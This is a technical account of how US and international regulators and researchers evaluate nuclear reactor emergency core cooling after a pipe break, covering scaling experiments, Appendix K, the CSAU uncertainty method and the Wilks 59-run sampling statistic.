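Bestion and colleagues explain the difficulty by writing the laws of conservation of mass, energy and momentum in dimensionless form. This gives a list of ratios, such as the inertia of the steam relative to the weight of the water it pushes against. A reduced-size facility would behave like the plant if all these ratios were equal in both, but no such facility can match them all at once. The remaining mismatch is called a scaling distortion. Designers try to match the ratios that govern the dominant process, but that process changes from one phase of the accident to the next. Bestion and colleagues consider some distortion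 inevitable in a system as complex as a reactor, and say it is hard to determine how much is acceptable.

The downcomer during reflood gives a worked example. Steam made in the core flows through the unbroken loops into the top of the downcomer, and then sideways around it to the broken pipe. On its way it picks up water and carries it out of the break. Consider a full-height model at 1/20 of the plant's volume, with the vessel's diameter and the gap of the downcomer both √20 ≈ 4.5 times smaller:

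- The steam flow is 1/20 of the plant's.
- The passage that the steam takes sideways has an area of gap times height. The height is unchanged, so this area is 1/4.5 of the plant's.
- The sideways speed is therefore (1/20) ÷ (1/4.5) ≈ 0.22 of the plant's.

The steam in the model moves up the downcomer at the correct speed but around it at less than a quarter of the correct speed. Slower steam sweeps away less water, so the model keeps water that the plant would lose, and applying its result directly to the plant would overestimate the cooling. The extra hot metal in the narrow model has the opposite effect, because it boils more water away. Tests in the model alone cannot show which distortion is larger.

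Leach and Linebarger extended the LOFT results to commercial plants by calculating the same accident for one of them, Zion, with the settings that had reproduced the quench in L2-2. According to the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory's *Summary of LOCE L2-2/L2-3 analysis and LOFT/zion prototypic study*, Zion resembles Trojan, the plant on which the designers had based LOFT. The calculated behaviour of Zion agreed closely with the LOFT measurements. Leach and Linebarger concluded that the scaling was accurate, that large plants would probably quench early too, and that Appendix K contained "significantly more conservatism" than people had thought.

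The conclusion was reasonable, but it rested on comparing a measurement in a small reactor with a calculation for a large one, and the model used in the calculation had just failed to predict the quench in L2-3. Bestion and colleagues point out that the correlations in such codes may depend strongly on the size and shape of the test rig that supplied the data. However, they report that the codes did not necessarily become less accurate as the experiments got larger. Even so, they hold that a code can pass every available test and still be wrong about something in a power plant. Only a full-size experiment could settle questions such as the path of water in the downcomer.

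### The full-size vessel

The largest test facilities of the mid-1970s were roughly 100 to 1,000 times smaller than a power reactor. A full-size facility with a heated core would have been too expensive and technically impractical, so researchers from Germany, Japan and the United States proposed dividing the problem. The resulting 2D/3D Program took about 15 years and cost about $500 million. It was named for two- and three-dimensional flows, which a narrow test rig suppresses. *Reactor Safety Issues Resolved by the 2D/3D Program* (Damerell and Simons, 1993) summarises the results.

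Japan built two facilities with electrically heated cores at 1/20 scale. The Cylindrical Core Test Facility tested the core and the system as a whole, and the Slab Core Test Facility tested flow across the core. Germany built the Upper Plenum Test Facility (UPTF), which had a full-size vessel, downcomer and pipes, with a simulator that injected steam and water in place of a core. The United States supplied advanced instruments and the TRAC code, which linked the findings of the three facilities to one another and to real plants.

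In the UPTF tests, emergency water injected into the cold leg next to the broken one was almost completely lost, while most of the water injected into the cold legs farther away reached the bottom of the vessel before blowdown ended. In a wide downcomer, water can come down on one side while steam leaves on the other, which a calculation that treats the downcomer as a single pipe cannot represent. The effect seen in Semiscale was therefore real, but in a full-size vessel it applies to only part of the water.

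For each type of emergency system the programme studied, water had filled the bottom of the vessel up to the lower edge of the structure around the core by the end of blowdown. The period in which the core has almost no cooling is therefore much shorter than the licensing calculations assumed. Damerell and Simons estimate that this eliminates a potential rise of 180°F (100 K) in cladding temperature.

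Another common assumption proved optimistic. Safety analyses usually assumed that the downcomer stayed full, up to the level where water spills into the broken pipe, throughout reflood. In plants with injection into the cold legs, boiling on the hot walls and steam carrying water away can lower the level by up to a metre, which reduces the pressure driving water into the core. This raises the peak temperature by about 27°F (15 K). The 1/20-scale facilities had shown too small a contribution from steam, because steam carried off more water as the facilities got larger, as the arithmetic above would suggest.

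Steam rising from the core carries water droplets towards the steam generators, where they boil. The additional steam raises the pressure above the core and slows the water rising in it, a process called steam binding. In the tests, much of the carried water settled out in the space above the core and in the pipes beyond it, which delayed its arrival at the steam generator tubes by 20 to 30 seconds. Damerell and Simons estimate that this settling lowers the peak temperature during reflood by about 325°F (180 K), the largest effect they quantify.

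These findings fit the study that Boyack and colleagues cite, in which five of the conservatisms together accounted for about 700°F. Analysts removed them in this order: the pessimistic metal-steam reaction rate, the decay heat assumption, the assumed loss of emergency water, and two assumptions about water separating from steam above the core. UPTF provided full-size evidence on the last three.

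When the accumulators run empty, the nitrogen that drove the water out follows it into the circuit and pushes a surge of water into the core. TRAC predicted that this surge quenches the hottest parts, but the programme's facilities could not measure its effect on core temperatures. Results also varied with the design of the plant, so even full-size data apply only to the arrangement of pipes and nozzles that produced them. German plants inject water into the hot legs as well as the cold ones, and some of the hot-leg water falls straight through the core. In tests of plants that inject directly into the downcomer, the jets broke the water up and more of it was lost, until researchers opened valves that let steam pass from above the core into the downcomer.

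### The case against Appendix K

The most practical complaint was that the conservative calculations cost plant owners money. An owner may run the hottest fuel rod only at a power for which the calculated temperature in an accident stays below 2,200°F, so a result that is hundreds of degrees too high restricts a plant that is in no danger of reaching the limit. Boyack and colleagues list the prescriptions that significantly affected the design and operation of pressurised water reactors: the heat stored in the fuel, the factor of 1.2 on decay heat, the assumed loss of emergency water, the ban on renewed nucleate boiling, and the treatment of the pumps and of the reflood rate. With more calculated margin, owners could raise the power of their plants, keep fuel in the reactor for longer, refuel less often, and place fresh fuel further from the edge of the core so that fewer neutrons escape.

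A further complaint was that the prescribed calculation described an accident that would not happen. It assumes that the core stays dry through blowdown, that all the early emergency water is lost, and that the vessel is empty when blowdown ends. The LOFT and UPTF experiments showed water in the core within seconds and a full lower vessel. Engineers who learn about the accident from the licensing calculation may therefore misjudge which equipment matters and when.

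Finally, the rule had focused attention on the largest break, but the leak at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 was small. A valve at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure in the cooling circuit, had stuck open. The gauge showed the pressurizer filling up, so the operators cut back the emergency water, although the core was losing coolant.

LOFT's managers then moved the small-break tests to an earlier date. On 31 May 1979, in test L3-0, the operators opened the relief valve on top of LOFT's pressurizer with almost no heat in the core. Leach and Linebarger report that the pressurizer filled once water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil. A full pressurizer therefore did not mean that the reactor was full of water. The gauge showed the pressurizer full from 73 to 1,420 seconds and read too high, because it did not correct for the temperature of the water. All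 the codes did well on the first phase, when only steam escaped, but none calculated the later pressure correctly, and TRAC and RELAP5 did not calculate a full pressurizer. Leach and Linebarger concluded that the modelling of small breaks lagged behind that of large ones.

This is decent evidence of neglect but weaker evidence against Appendix K itself. Part of the error came from the valve, because nobody knew how it behaved with a mixture of steam and water. The rule had also required calculations for small breaks from the start. But owners who needed a licence had reason to spend their effort on whichever break gave the highest calculated temperature, and pessimistic assumptions strongly influenced which break that was.

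Defenders of the old calculation could reply that its margin protected against errors nobody had found yet, and that the small loss of power under the 1971 interim criteria was acceptable in return. Some of the experimental results supported this argument. LOFT's early quench disappeared when the operators switched off the pumps, so a licence that relied on the quench would also have relied on the pumps running. A model adjusted to fit one test failed on the next. The assumption of a full downcomer was wrong in the dangerous direction, but the cladding would still have been safe because the 27°F error was small compared with the 700°F margin.

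The disagreement is about whether the margin is in the right place. Pessimistic assumptions about how the vessel refills cover other errors that would make the cladding hotter during reflood. They don't help an operator who misreads a gauge during a small leak, and a regulator can't use them to tell how much margin will remain after the next change to the fuel. The critics' case was strong where experiments had measured a specific item, such as the emergency water lost at full scale. It was weaker for phenomena that no experiment had yet included, and there the old margin was still valuable.

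### From a mixed method to the 1988 rule

The NRC staff first tried a compromise, set out in a 1983 paper to the Commission, SECY-83-472. The law still required the Appendix K features but not pessimism elsewhere, so the analyst could add the prescribed features to an otherwise realistic code. The analyst also made a fully realistic calculation, estimated its uncertainty, and showed that the temperature calculated with the prescribed features was higher than the realistic one at the 95% level. The realistic calculation thus showed how conservative the legally required one was. Boyack and colleagues report that in 1985 the NRC approved a realistic method of this period for boiling water reactors, the other common type, and that the method later helped to identify requirements on emergency cooling that could be relaxed.

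This left every applicant with two sets of calculations. An NRC staff paper laid out several options for a permanent change. One was to revise only the Appendix K models that new data had shown to be unrealistic or too conservative. Another was to allow realistic models and lower the limits of 2,200°F and 17% oxidation far enough to cover the models' uncertainty. A third was to allow realistic models, require an evaluation of the overall uncertainty, and keep the limits unchanged.

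If the regulator lowers the limit, it estimates the uncertainty once for all plants and codes, and an applicant gets no more credit for a good model than for a bad one. Requiring each applicant to quantify the uncertainty gives applicants a reason to improve their models and data, because better ones produce a narrower range and more usable margin. However, the regulator must then judge whether each estimate of uncertainty is honest and complete.

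The NRC approved the new rule in August 1988 and published it that September as *Emergency Core Cooling Systems; Revisions to Acceptance Criteria* (1988). It reviewed the five acceptance criteria, found them still appropriate and left them unchanged. The revised regulation calls for an evaluation model that realistically describes the reactor's behaviour during a loss-of-coolant accident. The applicant has to compare the model with applicable experiments, identify and assess the uncertainties in the method and inputs, and account for them so that there is "a high level of probability" that the calculated accident stays within the criteria.

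The rule did not define a "high level of probability", but Regulatory Guide 1.157, which the NRC issued in 1989, accepted 95%. The staff chose that figure mainly because they had long used it for other limits on heat transfer in reactor cores. A regulatory guide describes a way of complying that the staff will accept, and an applicant may propose another. The guide also let applicants concentrate on the peak cladding temperature if they could show that meeting its limit with 95% probability meant meeting the other criteria with at least the same probability.

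The 95% means that if a pipe breaks and a piece of safety equipment also fails, the hottest cladding has at most a 5% probability of exceeding 2,200°F. The yearly probability of such temperatures at a given plant is far smaller, because large pipe breaks are very rare.

Neither the rule nor the guide prescribed a single procedure for arriving at the 95% figure. To show that the figure could be calculated, the NRC and its contractors developed a 14-step method, published in 1989, with a separate step for the effect of scale. Plant owners did not have to use this or any other realistic method, because they could still use Appendix K. More than ten years later, an NRC staff paper still described both routes as options for owners.

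## Code scaling, applicability and uncertainty: the 1989 method step by step

Code scaling, applicability and uncertainty (CSAU) is a 14-step method that the NRC and its contractors published in 1989. It produces a mean and a 95% value for the peak cladding temperature. A panel called the Technical Program Group devised the method and demonstrated it on one plant and one accident. Boyack and colleagues, members of the group, published an overview in 1988, and the full account is the NRC's *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins: Application of Code Scaling, Applicability, and Uncertainty Evaluation* (1989).

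People from the NRC, three national laboratories, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a private company, S. Levy, Inc., wrote the overview. Carlson (2003), presenting a later industrial method in *Realistic Large Break LOCA Methodology*, remarks that nobody from industry sat on the panel, presumably meaning the reactor vendors and plant owners who would have to use its work. The group also wanted to give the NRC experience in auditing such calculations, and CSAU became a standard for audits. When Westinghouse submitted its own realistic method, the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory checked it for the NRC against CSAU, Regulatory Guide 1.157 and the rule itself.

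Steps 1 to 6 establish what a computer code must be able to model for the accident and whether the chosen code can do so. Steps 7 to 10 compare the code with experiments to find out how wrong it may be, and steps 11 to 14 calculate how those errors affect the predicted temperature. In the demonstration, the group made the decisions and laboratory staff did much of the supporting analysis. In a licence application, the owner or its contractor makes the decisions and the NRC reviews them.

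### Steps 1 to 3: the accident and its phenomena

In step 1, the analyst specifies the accident. A code may be accurate for a large break and poor for a small one, as the LOFT tests had shown, so an uncertainty figure applies only to the accident it was calculated for. The analyst also divides the accident into phases, because fewer processes matter in any one phase than in the whole. In step 2, the analyst specifies the plant, because the number of loops or the fuel design can change which processes matter. The group chose a large cold-leg break in a Westinghouse pressurised water reactor with four loops and fuel rods in 17-by-17 bundles.

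Step 3 uses these two choices to build a phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT). Experts list the physical processes that could plausibly occur in each part of the plant and rank them by their influence on the safety criterion. The ranking is meant to save money, because quantifying the uncertainty of every process would take far too many resources.

Two teams judged which phenomena matter most in a large-break loss-of-coolant accident (LBLOCA), according to *Phenomena identification and ranking tables (PIRT) for LBLOCA*. A panel of experts named the processes it considered most important. In parallel, a group of experienced analysts listed every plausible phenomenon, however minor, and compared each one with every other in the same component. These comparisons used the analytical hierarchy process, which *Ranking Significant Phenomena in Physical Systems* (Dimenna and Larson,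 1990) describes as a way of combining engineers' judgements.

An invented example shows the mathematics. Suppose an engineer considers phenomenon A twice as important as B, B three times as important as C, and A four times as important as C. Each entry in the matrix gives the importance of the row relative to the column:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |

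The ranking is the matrix's principal eigenvector, the set of weights w that satisfies Mw = λw for the largest possible λ. The weights are about 0.56 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.12 for C, and λ is 3.02. With perfectly consistent answers, λ would be exactly 3, the number of phenomena. The engineer's answers are slightly inconsistent because she rated A twice as important as B and B three times as important as C, which implies a ratio of six between A and C, but she said four. The calculation can expose such contradictions, but it can't detect answers that are wrong but consistent with each other.

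### A ranking table in detail

In *Development of a PIRT (Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table)*, Hanson, Wilson and colleagues show how experts arrived at their scores. They applied the first three steps of CSAU to the L-Reactor at the Savannah River Site, a government reactor that made nuclear materials instead of electricity.

Three panels worked independently, sharing design information, test data and simulations but not their rankings. One was the project's advisory group, with members from universities, laboratories and industry. The others were made up of senior analysts from Idaho and staff from Savannah River. Each panel ranked the components of the plant, then the phenomena within each component, and the hierarchy process combined the two rankings into a system-wide score from 1 to 9 for each phenomenon. The advisory group then compared the three tables and settled most differences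 by technical argument. Where a phenomenon's score remained in dispute, the group kept the phenomenon and gave it the highest of the disputed scores.

The panels scored two phases separately. In the first two seconds after the break, the danger was that flow through some fuel assemblies would become unstable before the safety rods could stop the chain reaction. Later the danger was that the fuel would dry out while emergency water was coming in. The table gives all the high scores and some of the others.

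| Phase | High (7 to 9) | Medium (4 to 6) | Low (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two seconds | Water flashing to steam in the fuel assemblies (9); boiling on the fuel in water still below its boiling point (9); delay of the safety rods (8); division of flow between channels (7); uneven power (7); thermal properties of the fuel (7); flow through the break (7) | Pressure distribution above the fuel (6); pump performance (5) | Dissolved gas (3); pressure waves in the pipes (2) |
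| Emergency cooling | Division of flow between channels (9); heat transfer inside the solid fuel (8); water level above the fuel (8); decay heat and local power (7); pump performance and degradation (7) | Mixing above the fuel (6); water level in the reactor tank (6) | Surface properties of the fuel (3); air drawn in with the water (2) |

The score for pump performance rose from 5 to 7 between the phases, and a single table for the whole accident would have hidden the change. Hanson and colleagues treated every phenomenon that scored 5 or more as dominant, which left about 27% of the plausible ones. The scores also depend on the safety criterion. For the first phase, the experts considered four criteria and chose the onset of significant steam in the channels, partly because enough experimental data would exist to evaluate its uncertainty.

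For the Westinghouse plant, six groups of phenomena came through as highly ranked:

- the flow through the break
- the heat stored in the fuel and the fuel's response
- the behaviour of the pumps with a mixture of water and steam
- steam binding
- the loss of emergency water that bypasses the core
- gas that does not condense, such as the nitrogen from the accumulators

The other phenomena stay in the simulation if the code has a model of them, but the analyst assigns them no uncertainty. The effect of this omission depends on whether the neglected errors are related. Suppose thirty neglected processes could each shift the peak temperature by 10°F. If the errors are independent, they typically combine to about √30 × 10 ≈ 55°F, which is small compared with the margins in this field. If they all shift the temperature in the same direction, the total is 300°F. The experts rank the phenomena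 one at a time, so their table is little help in deciding which case applies.

Ranking by importance alone can also mislead, because a moderately important process that the code models badly can cause more error than an important one that it models well. *Modified Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) for Uncertainty Analysis* therefore ranks phenomena twice, by their effect on the accident and by how credible their models are. Pourgol-Mohammad, Mosleh and Modarres (2007), in *Integrated Methodology for Thermal-Hydraulics Code Uncertainty Analysis*, adopt this double ranking and also correct the final result with data from integral tests, to cover sources of uncertainty that experts missed or screened out. Neither remedy helps much if an omitted phenomenon is also absent from the tests, a problem that arose later with fuel escaping from burst tubes.

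### Steps 4 to 6: a frozen code and its documents

In Step 4, the analysts select a version of a code and freeze it. Nobody may change the program until the evaluation is complete, and any later change must be traceable by an auditor. The group froze TRAC-PF1/MOD1, Version 14.3. System codes were in constant development, and improving one formula can alter results elsewhere. Without the freeze, comparing the code with experiments in March would be weak evidence of its accuracy in a plant calculation in June.

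Freezing the code means that errors discovered during the analysis stay in it. The group found that TRAC applied the Forslund-Rohsenow heat-transfer correlation in a way that underestimated the fuel temperature, so they calculated the effect separately and added it to the final temperature.

Step 5 collects the user manual, the user guide, reports on earlier comparisons with experiments, and a new kind of report that the NRC asked its contractors to write for each best-estimate code. For every fitted formula in the code, the new report gives the source, the underlying data, the accuracy, and the evidence that the formula holds at full reactor size and under reactor conditions. It covers the formulas as programmers implemented them, which may differ from the published versions, as the erroneous heat-transfer formula in TRAC did.

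These documents count as evidence because the program's output does not show where its formulas came from. A correlation fitted to data from a narrow tube at low pressure will still produce a number for a reactor at high pressure, and that number will look no different from a valid one. A reviewer can discover the misuse only if somebody has recorded the range of the original data.

In step 6 the analyst compares the ranking table with the documents, matches each highly ranked phenomenon to models in the code, and checks whether the models' accuracy and data are good enough. The group concluded that TRAC could simulate the key processes but found several deficiencies. For example, the code could follow nitrogen that enters the circuit after the accumulators have emptied, but had no model for nitrogen dissolved in the water. This step produces a decision on whether to use the code, a list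 of the settings that represent the important phenomena, and a list of defects to make up for later.

### Steps 7 to 10: measuring the code against experiments

Step 7 assembles the assessment matrix, a list of experiments that cover the important phenomena and the defects found in step 6. It has to include both separate-effects and integral tests. Step 8 decides how to divide the plant into cells. The cells have to be small enough to capture the important processes but few enough for the calculation to finish in a reasonable time, and the group relied on past experience to choose the division. The analyst must then use the same division for the experiments as for the plant, because otherwise the measured accuracy would be that of a different model.

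In step 9, the analyst runs the frozen code on the experiments and splits the disagreement between calculation and measurement into a bias (the average error in one direction) and a spread around that average. Separate-effects tests, at full size where available, show how accurate the individual models are, and integral tests show how the code performs as a whole.

The group knew TRAC's errors in predicting the temperatures measured in Semiscale, LOFT and the Japanese core facilities, but those errors do not transfer directly to a full-size plant. It used these results to confirm that the code reproduced the dominant processes and to check that the final uncertainty for the plant was plausible in size.

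Step 10 assesses the effect of scale by comparing the code with tests of the same process at several sizes. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory did this for the emergency water that bypasses the core, using downcomer tests at 1/15, 2/15 and 1/5 scale and in the full-size German vessel, UPTF. TRAC delivered too much water to the bottom of the vessel at the smaller scales and too little at full scale. An analyst with only the small tests would have raised the calculated temperature to correct for the excess water, when the full-size data called for lowering it.

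Some of the work in these steps does not require the large code, TRAC. Brookhaven used a simple model of a single fuel rod to find which of the many settings for stored heat deserved attention. The method also allows analysts to bound an effect instead of simulating it, as they did for the bypass error.

Seven parameters remained for the first temperature peak, during blowdown. The group took each parameter's range either from comparing the code with experiments or from data on the possible states of the reactor, which step 11 covers.

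| Parameter | Meaning | Where the range came from |
|---|---|---|
| Peaking factor | Power at the hottest spot relative to the core average | Reactor state |
| Gap conductance | How easily heat crosses the gap between pellet and tube | Reactor state |
| Fuel conductivity | How easily heat moves through the pellet | Reactor state |
| Heat transfer coefficient | How well the fluid cools the tube | Code and experiment |
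| Break discharge coefficient | Adjustment to the calculated flow through the break | Code and experiment |
| Pump characteristic | How the pumps behave when steam mixes with the water | Code and experiment |
| Minimum film-boiling temperature | Roughly, how cool the tube must be before water can wet it again | Code and experiment |

### Steps 11 to 14: from ranges to a temperature

In step 11, the analyst looks for the most probable state of the plant when the pipe breaks and the distribution around it, because the three reactor-state parameters change as the fuel ages and vary with manufacturing tolerances.

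In step 12 the analyst varies the parameters in the plant model and records the peak temperature each time. The group obtained 184 peak temperatures from TRAC: 22 by changing one parameter, 98 by changing two at once, 57 by changing three, and 7 by changing four.

Next the group needed the probability of each temperature, which would have taken many thousands of TRAC results. It therefore fitted response surfaces, formulas that approximate the code's output over the chosen ranges. A common form is a quadratic:

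T ≈ b₀ + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢᵢxᵢ² + Σ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Here T is the peak temperature, each x is a parameter, and the b values are coefficients chosen to fit the calculated temperatures. The last sum runs over pairs of parameters and accounts for the effect of one depending on the other. A quadratic in seven parameters has 1 + 7 + 7 + 21 = 36 coefficients, so 184 results are more than enough to determine them. A full grid with only three values for each parameter would take 3⁷ = 2,187 calculations.

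A computer can evaluate such a formula almost instantly, so the group calculated a temperature for each of 50,000 random combinations of the parameters, then found the mean and the value that 95% of the results did not exceed. It gave every parameter a uniform distribution, in which all values inside the range are equally likely, because the literature supported no particular shape and a uniform one assumes the least prior knowledge. For blowdown, the mean was 1,162°F (628°C) and the 95% value was 1,447°F (786°C).

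Step 13 combines the sampling results with effects that the sampling left out. Citing limited data, cost and schedule, the group evaluated five of these effects separately with bounding calculations and added the results as biases. Step 14 states the total uncertainty.

| Peak cladding temperature, °F | Blowdown | First reflood peak | Second reflood peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean from sampling | 1,162 | 978 | 758 |
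| 95% value from sampling | 1,447 | 1,399 | 1,336 |
| Bias: hottest channel not modelled in detail | +63 | +25 | −14 |
| Bias: dissolved nitrogen | none | +18 | +18 |
| Bias: error in the heat-transfer formula | +47 | +84 | +160 |
| Bias: steam binding | none | −9 | +106 |
| Bias: emergency water bypassing the core | none | −34 | −34 |
| Sum of biases | +110 | +84 | +236 |
| Total mean | 1,272 | 1,062 | 994 |
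| Total 95% value | 1,557 | 1,483 | 1,572 |

The highest 95% value, 1,572°F (856°C), is 628°F below the legal limit of 2,200°F. Boyack and colleagues concluded that the plant had a significant margin. They did not evaluate the other acceptance criteria, reasoning that the cladding stayed too cool for oxidation and hydrogen production to start.

The result would have been hard to foresee from a single realistic run. On average the fuel is hottest during blowdown, but the highest 95% value comes in the second reflood peak, even though the mean there is nearly 300°F lower than in blowdown. The gap between the sampled mean and the sampled 95% value grows from 285°F in blowdown to 421°F in the first reflood peak and 578°F in the second, because errors accumulate as the accident goes on. The largest biases also occur late in the accident.

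Boyack and colleagues point out that better models could eliminate the two largest biases, which come from the heat-transfer formula and steam binding and add up to 266°F. The final temperature would fall only by the amount the bounding calculations had overstated these errors, because a corrected code would itself predict hotter fuel.

The figure also applies to only one plant in one set of conditions, so it is not an upper estimate for pressurised water reactors in general. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's timeline of the large break in American designs gives an average reflood peak of 1,680°F, which is higher than the demonstration's 95% value of 1,572°F, though differences in plant, fuel and power may account for that.

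### Calculation and judgement

A statement like "95% of the time below 1,447°F" sounds like a measured frequency. The calculation behind it combines computed results with decisions that experts took on partial evidence:

| Ingredient | Computed or measured | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| Six groups of dominant phenomena | Check that the comparisons were consistent | The comparisons themselves and the cut-off |
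| Seven parameters | Fuel-rod model that shortened the list | Which code settings stand for which phenomenon |
| Ranges | Tests, plant data | Which tests count, and where each range ends |
| Uniform distributions | | Adopted for want of evidence |
| 184 temperatures | TRAC | The division of the plant into cells |
| Response surfaces and samples | Fit and 50,000 draws | The form of the surface |
| Five biases | Supporting calculations and tests | The choice to bound them, and how far |

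Sampling is the most precise part of the method and matters least. With 50,000 draws, chance would move the share of results below the estimated 95% value by only about a tenth of a percentage point. But if an expert had set one important range too narrow, the estimated value could be off by tens of degrees or more, and drawing more samples would not reveal the error.

The uniform distributions are pessimistic within each range because they give the extremes as much weight as the middle. They assign zero probability to values outside the range, so whether the overall result is pessimistic depends on where the end points are set.

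The group treated scale differently from most of the other parameters, subtracting 34°F from the reflood peaks. The tests established the direction of TRAC's error, but the size of the correction came from a bounding argument. The group then added the biases equally to the mean and the 95% value, which shifts the whole distribution without widening it. This is sound if each bias is a true bound, but if a bias is only a best estimate, it leaves out the uncertainty of that estimate. The biases were small compared with the 628°F of remaining margin, so they did not affect the conclusion for this plant, though they might for a plant closer to the limit.

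### Objections and replies

Cost was an obvious difficulty, because the method calls for an inventory of every plausible phenomenon, complete documentation of the code, simulations of many experiments, and then the plant calculations. To save money in the demonstration, the group left out a detailed model of the hottest channel, which TRAC could have handled, and accepted a 63°F bias in blowdown instead. Boyack and colleagues answer that the ranking keeps the work affordable. They also did not prescribe every detail, and offered the 14 steps as a framework that others could use to check whether cheaper alternatives were complete.

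The most widely applicable objection is that the method depends on expert opinion at nearly every step. Boyack and colleagues call sound engineering judgement, with external peer review, an integral part of the process, and argue that the method makes each judgement visible and traceable. This is a fair reply, since an auditor can find where the experts made a decision, but it doesn't establish that they decided correctly. Independent panels and the rule of keeping disputed phenomena help more, though different experts still produce different ranking tables. Pourgol-Mohammad and colleagues set the original ranking beside those of the vendors AREVA and Westinghouse, and shade the phenomena that the tables have in common.

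An older study supports the experts' judgment about the fuel. Its analysts ran about 200 blowdown calculations with the code RELAP4, used 134 of them, and found that seven inputs dominated the peak temperature. The three most important were the width of the pellet-tube gap, the peaking factor and the conductivity of the fuel, according to a summary in the NRC's files. All three have close counterparts among CSAU's seven parameters. The analysts also fitted twelve response surfaces under different statistical assumptions. The summary describes the assumptions as "completely arbitrary" but the similarity of the results as encouraging.

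That is some reassurance about the uniform distributions, but less about the smooth surface, because all twelve surfaces came from the same runs. If the code's output changes abruptly, as when fuel quenches early at one break flow and stays hot at a slightly different one, a smooth formula may hide the change. In addition, none of the 184 TRAC points had more than four parameters away from their central values, while practically every one of the 50,000 samples had all seven away from them. The surface gives good answers for those samples only if the parameters act mostly alone or in small groups.

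The group had some protection against such an error. *Quantifying reactor safety margins. Pt. 6*, published in 1990 with the group's other papers, estimates the cladding temperature from physical arguments and engineering formulas and compares the result with estimates from large codes. This comparison should reveal a gross error in the surface. The check is not fully independent, however, because the simple method was developed from the understanding of the accident that CSAU had produced, and its contributors mostly came from the same institutions.

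Analysts have since also used fitted formulas to classify the inputs that drive the peak temperature. *Sensitivity Analysis by the Use of a Surrogate Model in LB-LOCA* does this for LOFT test L2-5 with the French code CATHARE. It recommends kriging, which estimates values between calculated points from how similar nearby points are, instead of a single global formula. For the 95% value, the main alternative was to drop the surface and sample the code directly, which became practical in the following decade.

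### Regulatory Guide 1.203

*Historical perspectives of BEPU research in US* describes CSAU as one acceptable approach among others. The NRC later refined it into the Evaluation Model Development and Assessment Process, set out in Regulatory Guide 1.203, *Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (December 2005). The guide covers accidents and disturbances across a plant's design basis, while the NRC had demonstrated CSAU on a single large break.

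The guide's first steps resemble those of CSAU. The analyst states the purpose of the analysis and the kind of plant and accident, chooses the figures of merit (the calculated quantities that decide whether the plant passes), divides the plant into systems and components, and ranks the phenomena. The guide also keeps CSAU's use of both separate-effects and integral tests, its requirement to examine the effect of scale, and its final statement of biases and uncertainties.

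The 2005 process has 20 steps in four groups, where CSAU had 14 in three. CSAU starts from an existing code, freezes it and estimates its error. Much of what the 2005 process adds concerns building the model. After ranking the phenomena, the analyst works out which dimensionless ratios a test must match, checks whether existing data are sufficient, and commissions new tests if they are not. The analyst plans the model only after settling the experimental data. In the last group of steps, the analyst tests the individual formulas and then the complete model, and decides explicitly whether the model is adequate. If it is not, the analyst goes back to an earlier step and corrects the model or finds more data.

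The guide does not require a full uncertainty analysis for every accident. For many accidents, an applicant may use suitably conservative inputs instead, but must still show that the calculation as a whole is conservative enough. The guide also allows the effort to vary with the case, so a small change to a well-tested model needs less work than a new model for a new type of plant.

Documentation is now a requirement of its own. An NRC review standard requires an applicant's documentation to cover the evaluation model, the process for identifying the accident scenario, the assessment of the code, the uncertainty analysis, a theory manual, a user manual and the quality assurance programme, which has no counterpart among the 14 steps.

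Westinghouse has used the process to build FULL SPECTRUM LOCA, a single realistic method for breaks of every size. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, analysts had traditionally treated large and small breaks separately, with different codes and different lists of important phenomena. Because the new method covers both, its ranking table has to include the violent flows from a severed main pipe and the slow boiling away of water in the core during a small leak.

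## Random sampling and the 95/95 statement, from the 1990s

The CSAU demonstration used a fitted formula in place of the reactor code to obtain its distribution of temperatures. Germany's reactor safety organisation, the Gesellschaft für Anlagen- und Reaktorsicherheit (GRS), developed a method that does not need the formula. Its analysts draw all the uncertain inputs at random, run the code itself 59 times or somewhat more, and compare the highest result with the limit.

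The method came from manufacturing, where Walter Shewhart, a founder of statistical quality control, wanted limits that would contain a stated share of a factory's products. In 1941 the mathematician Samuel Wilks proved that the extreme values of a random sample can serve as such limits. According to Mendizábal Sanz, GRS began to apply the idea to reactor accidents at the end of the 1980s, and most developers of realistic methods later adopted it. In 2007, Prosek and Mavko called it the commonly accepted approach in *The State-of-the-Art Theory and Applications of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainty Methods*.

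### The GRS method

For the peak cladding temperature, the analysis runs as follows:

1. The analyst lists the uncertain inputs. They include the state of the plant, such as its power, and settings of the code's own formulas, such as the heat transfer coefficient.
2. The analyst gives each input a range and a probability distribution, or a joint distribution if some inputs depend on one another.
3. A computer draws one value for every input at random. Together the values describe one possible accident.
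4. The code calculates that accident from beginning to end.
5. The analyst repeats steps 3 and 4 with fresh values and takes the highest of all the peak temperatures.

Every run varies all the inputs at once, and the code itself calculates the result for each combination. Abrupt changes in its output, such as an early quench, can therefore show up in the results instead of being smoothed out by a fitted surface.

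Analysts can also rank the inputs by their influence on the temperature. In the 2010 overview *Uncertainty Analysis Becoming Common Practice in Safety Assessment*, GRS engineer Glaeser recommends using this ranking to choose the next experiments and code improvements.

### Why 59 runs are enough

Under the chosen distributions, 95% of the results the code could produce lie below some temperature T₉₅, the 95th percentile. T₉₅ is unknown, so the analyst wants a number that is very probably at least as high.

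A single random run has a 0.95 chance of landing below T₉₅. The runs are independent, so the chance that all n of them land below it is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times, or 0.95ⁿ. The largest result is lower than T₉₅ only if this happens. In every other case at least one run has landed above T₉₅, so the largest result is above it too. The confidence that the largest result covers 95% of the possible ones is therefore

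confidence = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 58 runs the chance of failure is 0.95⁵⁸ = 0.0510, which is slightly too much. With 59 it is 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485, so the confidence is just over 95%. This is the 95/95 statement. For a probability P and a confidence C, the general form of Wilks' formula is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln P

| Share of results covered | Confidence | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 14 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 |
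| 95% | 99% | 90 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |

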